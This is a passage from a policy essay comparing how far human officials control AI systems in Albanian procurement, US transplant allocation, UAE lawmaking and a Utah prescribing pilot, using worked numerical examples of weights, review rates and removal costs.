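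The starting date is also uncertain. The economy minister hopes to bring AI into procurement by autumn of next year, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, but the headline of Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* (2026) puts the start within the autumn. The later date seems more likely, since Rama described the system as still to be built.

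Having a human make the final decision may protect less than it appears to. Suppose a ministry wants ambulances and receives two bids, one for €1 million with a quality score of 70 out of 100, and one for €1.15 million with a quality score of 90. The cheaper bid gets 100 points for price and the more expensive one gets about 87. If price counts for 70% of the total, the cheaper bid wins by 91 points to about 88. If price and quality count equally, the more expensive bid wins by about 88 to 85. The winner changes when the weight on price crosses about 60%, so an official who signs the award has decided little if the system set the weight. The system could have even more influence through the specifications. If it required delivery within 30 days and only one company could manage that, the official would have only one bid to approve.

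It is also unclear who could adjust those weights. IntelliNews reports that prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency that developed Diella of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks. Prosecutors had indicted nobody by August 2026, and Diella's own development was not among the suspect tenders. But the accusation shows why a system's lack of greed doesn't guarantee honest tenders. A dishonest official who could no longer choose a winner directly might still be able to lower the weight on price from 0.7 to 0.5, which would look like an ordinary policy decision.

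Companies that lose a tender can complain. They filed 1,151 complaints in 2024, up from 1,019 the year before, and the courts received appeals against 42 of the procurement commission's 1,050 decisions, according to Euronews Albania's *EU Report*. Those complaints concerned human decisions. Whether companies could successfully challenge an algorithm's evaluation in the same way depends partly on whether they could find out the weights it used. *AI in Public Procurement in Albania* (Brojka, 2026) finds that the 2024 changes to the procurement law allow AI without making clear who is accountable for it.

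Rama does have favourable figures. Contracts negotiated directly, without prior notice, fell from 31% of procedures in 2012 to 2.4% last year. In 2025, 23% of Albanian contracts received only one bid, compared with 32.3% in the European Union. These may well be real improvements, but Diella can't have caused them, because the system that would give it a role in tenders does not exist yet.

### Transplant scores in the United States

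Transplant allocation is almost the reverse of the Albanian case. A score that attracts little attention helps decide who gets an organ. A public body sets the score's weights, and surgeons may decline an organ on a patient's behalf.

Suppose the score combined urgency with expected benefit, each out of 100. One patient has 90 for urgency and 50 for benefit, and another has 60 and 75. If the two measures count equally, the first patient ranks higher, by 70 to 67.5. If urgency counts for 40%, the second does, by 69 to 66. A real score would have more parts, but the choice of weights would still determine the order of some patients. Under equal weights, the second patient would remain behind the first even if their doctors showed that every entry in the file was correct.

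A surgeon can override the score in only one direction, by turning down an organ that seems unsuitable. The surgeon probably knows things about the patient's condition that day that the score leaves out. Similar information seemed to help reviewers on the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County. But turning down one organ doesn't bring a better one, and a surgeon who thinks the weights are unfair to a patient can't correct them by declining offers. Police officers using VioGén could also adjust individual scores in only one direction, and had no say in the cutoffs.

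The outline does not establish how often surgeons decline, what patients can appeal against, what replacing the score would cost, or whether the present weights save more lives than earlier ones did. Answering these questions would require data from the transplant system.

### Drafting laws in the United Arab Emirates

In April 2025, the Cabinet of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) approved a "Regulatory Intelligence" system and a new office to run it. The system is meant to follow legislation worldwide and find gaps in UAE law. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet* forecasts that it will speed up lawmaking by up to 70% because research, drafting, evaluation and enactment will take less time. UAE Legislation, the government's legal portal, describes a system for drafting, developing and implementing regulations, under an office within the Cabinet's General Secretariat.

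According to Pinsent Masons' summary of a government white paper, the AI would help draft laws for review within parameters that people set, and would monitor a new law's effects against defined metrics. Policymakers could then issue guidance or adjust the law. *Smart Legislation with Human Oversight* (Al Ahdal, 2025) describes a similar cycle, in which the system measures a law's social and economic effects and recommends periodic updates under human oversight.

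Formally, the Cabinet still decides both the goal and the final text, but its control in practice depends largely on who chooses the metrics. If officials judge a new tenancy law by how quickly courts settle disputes, they will probably count it as a success when tenants give up their claims. A system that drafts the law, measures its effects and proposes the next amendment would also review its own work, so it could repeat an omission at each step.

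The forecast 70% time saving could also affect how much review laws receive. Suppose a law now takes 100 days, of which officials spend 30 on research, 30 on drafting, 30 on evaluation and 10 on enactment. Even if AI reduced research and drafting to zero days, 40 days would remain. To reach the forecast 30 days, officials would have to shorten evaluation or enactment as well. The real split may differ, and AI could make evaluation faster without making it worse. But a promise of speed gives officials a reason to see their own deliberation as the delay, which is the pressure Sahoo warned about.

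This case is poorly documented. The 70% figure is a forecast, and published descriptions of what the system should do can't show how many of its drafts have become law, how often officials reject them or whether the resulting laws are better. A faster process might be worse for the people subject to a law, because they would have less time to object. The UAE is a federation of monarchies, so its residents can't vote the Cabinet out if they dislike its laws.

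### Where the answers diverge

The table gives the position in late 2026. "Open" means that the evidence considered here does not settle the answer.

| | Utah's acne pilot | Albania's Diella | US transplant scores | UAE lawmaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the objective and weights? | The company proposed them and two state bodies approved them | Rama is responsible; weights for tenders open | A public body | The Cabinet set the programme; who chooses the metrics is open |
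| Who can override, and knowing what? | Physicians, who at first see every case beforehand and later audit a sample | Officials are meant to decide; what they will see is open | Surgeons can decline an organ, knowing the patient | Officials review drafts; how closely is open |
| What would removal cost? | Little at present | Little for the chatbot; open for the planned system | Open | Open |
| What can those affected contest? | Treatment, through a physician; harm, through the courts | Tender awards, through existing appeals | Open | Open |
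| Have results improved? | Too early to say | No improvement due to Diella so far | Open | Only a forecast of greater speed |

Diella has the grandest title of the four systems and, so far, probably the least power. Its title doesn't give it legal authority to decide anything as a minister. Utah's system has no title, but it can decide what medicine a patient puts on her face. The tasks assigned to an AI system are therefore a better guide to whether it governs than its title is. The title Rama gave Diella may still have had an effect if it made people less likely to ask which officials control the system.

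The transplant score clearly passes if the test is who sets the goal, because a public body chose the weights openly. That does little for a patient near the bottom of the list. Like the tenant whom the housing system correctly placed at 0.35, she needs a way to challenge the policy itself, and a surgeon's power to refuse organs doesn't give her one.

In the UAE, too, the system could remain entirely under its principal's control while the people subject to its laws had almost no control over it. Wiener had this worry about the governing machine, and giving the Cabinet a better way to override the system would not address it. By contrast, a Utah patient can reach a physician at any hour, even if no physician reviewed her prescription beforehand. She may be better protected than someone who can't appeal, even if an official reviewed that person's case in advance.

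The override view and the removal view lead to different conclusions about the Utah pilot. By the last stage, physicians will have stopped deciding most cases, so real authority over individual prescriptions will have moved to the system, but the state will still be able to end the pilot the next day. Which of these facts matters more depends on how much harm a wrong prescription does before somebody notices. A wrongly prescribed mild skin cream usually does little harm. If the system prescribed chemotherapy, the state's power to end the pilot would not be an adequate substitute for a doctor deciding each case. Utah's office applies the same reasoning when it demands more evidence for uses where a mistake would be more harmful or harder to undo.

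### The same software under less review

The Utah pilot also shows how a system can start governing without any change to its code. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 prescriptions are wrong, and each physician who reviews a wrong one has a 60% chance of noticing the error, independently of any colleague. In the first stage, a wrong prescription gets through only if both physicians miss it.

| Review of 1,000 prescriptions | Wrong ones that reach a pharmacy | Of these, found in later review | Never found by a reviewer |
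|---|---|---|---|
| Two physicians approve each one beforehand | about 3 | none | about 3 |
| One physician reviews each one within a week | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| One physician audits 10% each month | 20 | about 1 | about 19 |

The system's own error rate is 2% throughout. Complaints and reports of side effects would uncover some of the mistakes that the audit misses, so the last row is probably too pessimistic. Between the first stage and the last, the physicians' job changes from deciding what each patient gets to judging whether the system is good enough to go on deciding. Every prescription still goes out under a physician's licence, including the nine in ten that no physician may ever read. Those nine would count as solely automated under the British test of meaningful human involvement.

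This may be a sensible way to use physicians' time. If the system is right 98% of the time, physicians who read every prescription would read 49 good ones for each bad one, and after a year they might stop noticing the bad ones. The state also chose the change deliberately and published the conditions for it, unlike the housing supervisor, who gradually came to approve whatever she received. A council that wanted to hand over decisions openly could learn from the state's approach.

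A severe adverse event or a critical system failure must also halt automatic prescribing and bring back physician review of every case. The company needs enough physicians to do this. Suppose the service issues 3,000 prescriptions a month and each review takes five minutes. Auditing a tenth of them takes one physician 25 hours. Having two physicians approve every prescription takes 500 hours, and the company would need those hours immediately. If it had let its reviewers go, it would have to close the service or rush through the reviews. The state could test whether the company has enough physicians before an emergency by ordering a week of full review without warning.

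Even if the company keeps its staff, the service can become harder to remove as patients come to rely on it. If the state ended the pilot when only 200 people used it, their own doctors could treat them. If 20,000 used it and the state's clinics had 5,000 spare appointments a year, ending it would leave most of them without treatment for a long time. Officials would then hesitate to end the pilot over faults that would have led them to close it in its first month.

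Departing staff could have the same effect on lawmaking. Suppose a government needs 100 laws a year and employs 20 drafters, who can each write five without AI. Once a system produces the first drafts, six people might be enough to review them. The Cabinet would set the same parameters and sign the same final texts as before. But if it lost confidence in the system, the six could draft only 30 laws a year, and they might not have written one themselves for several years.
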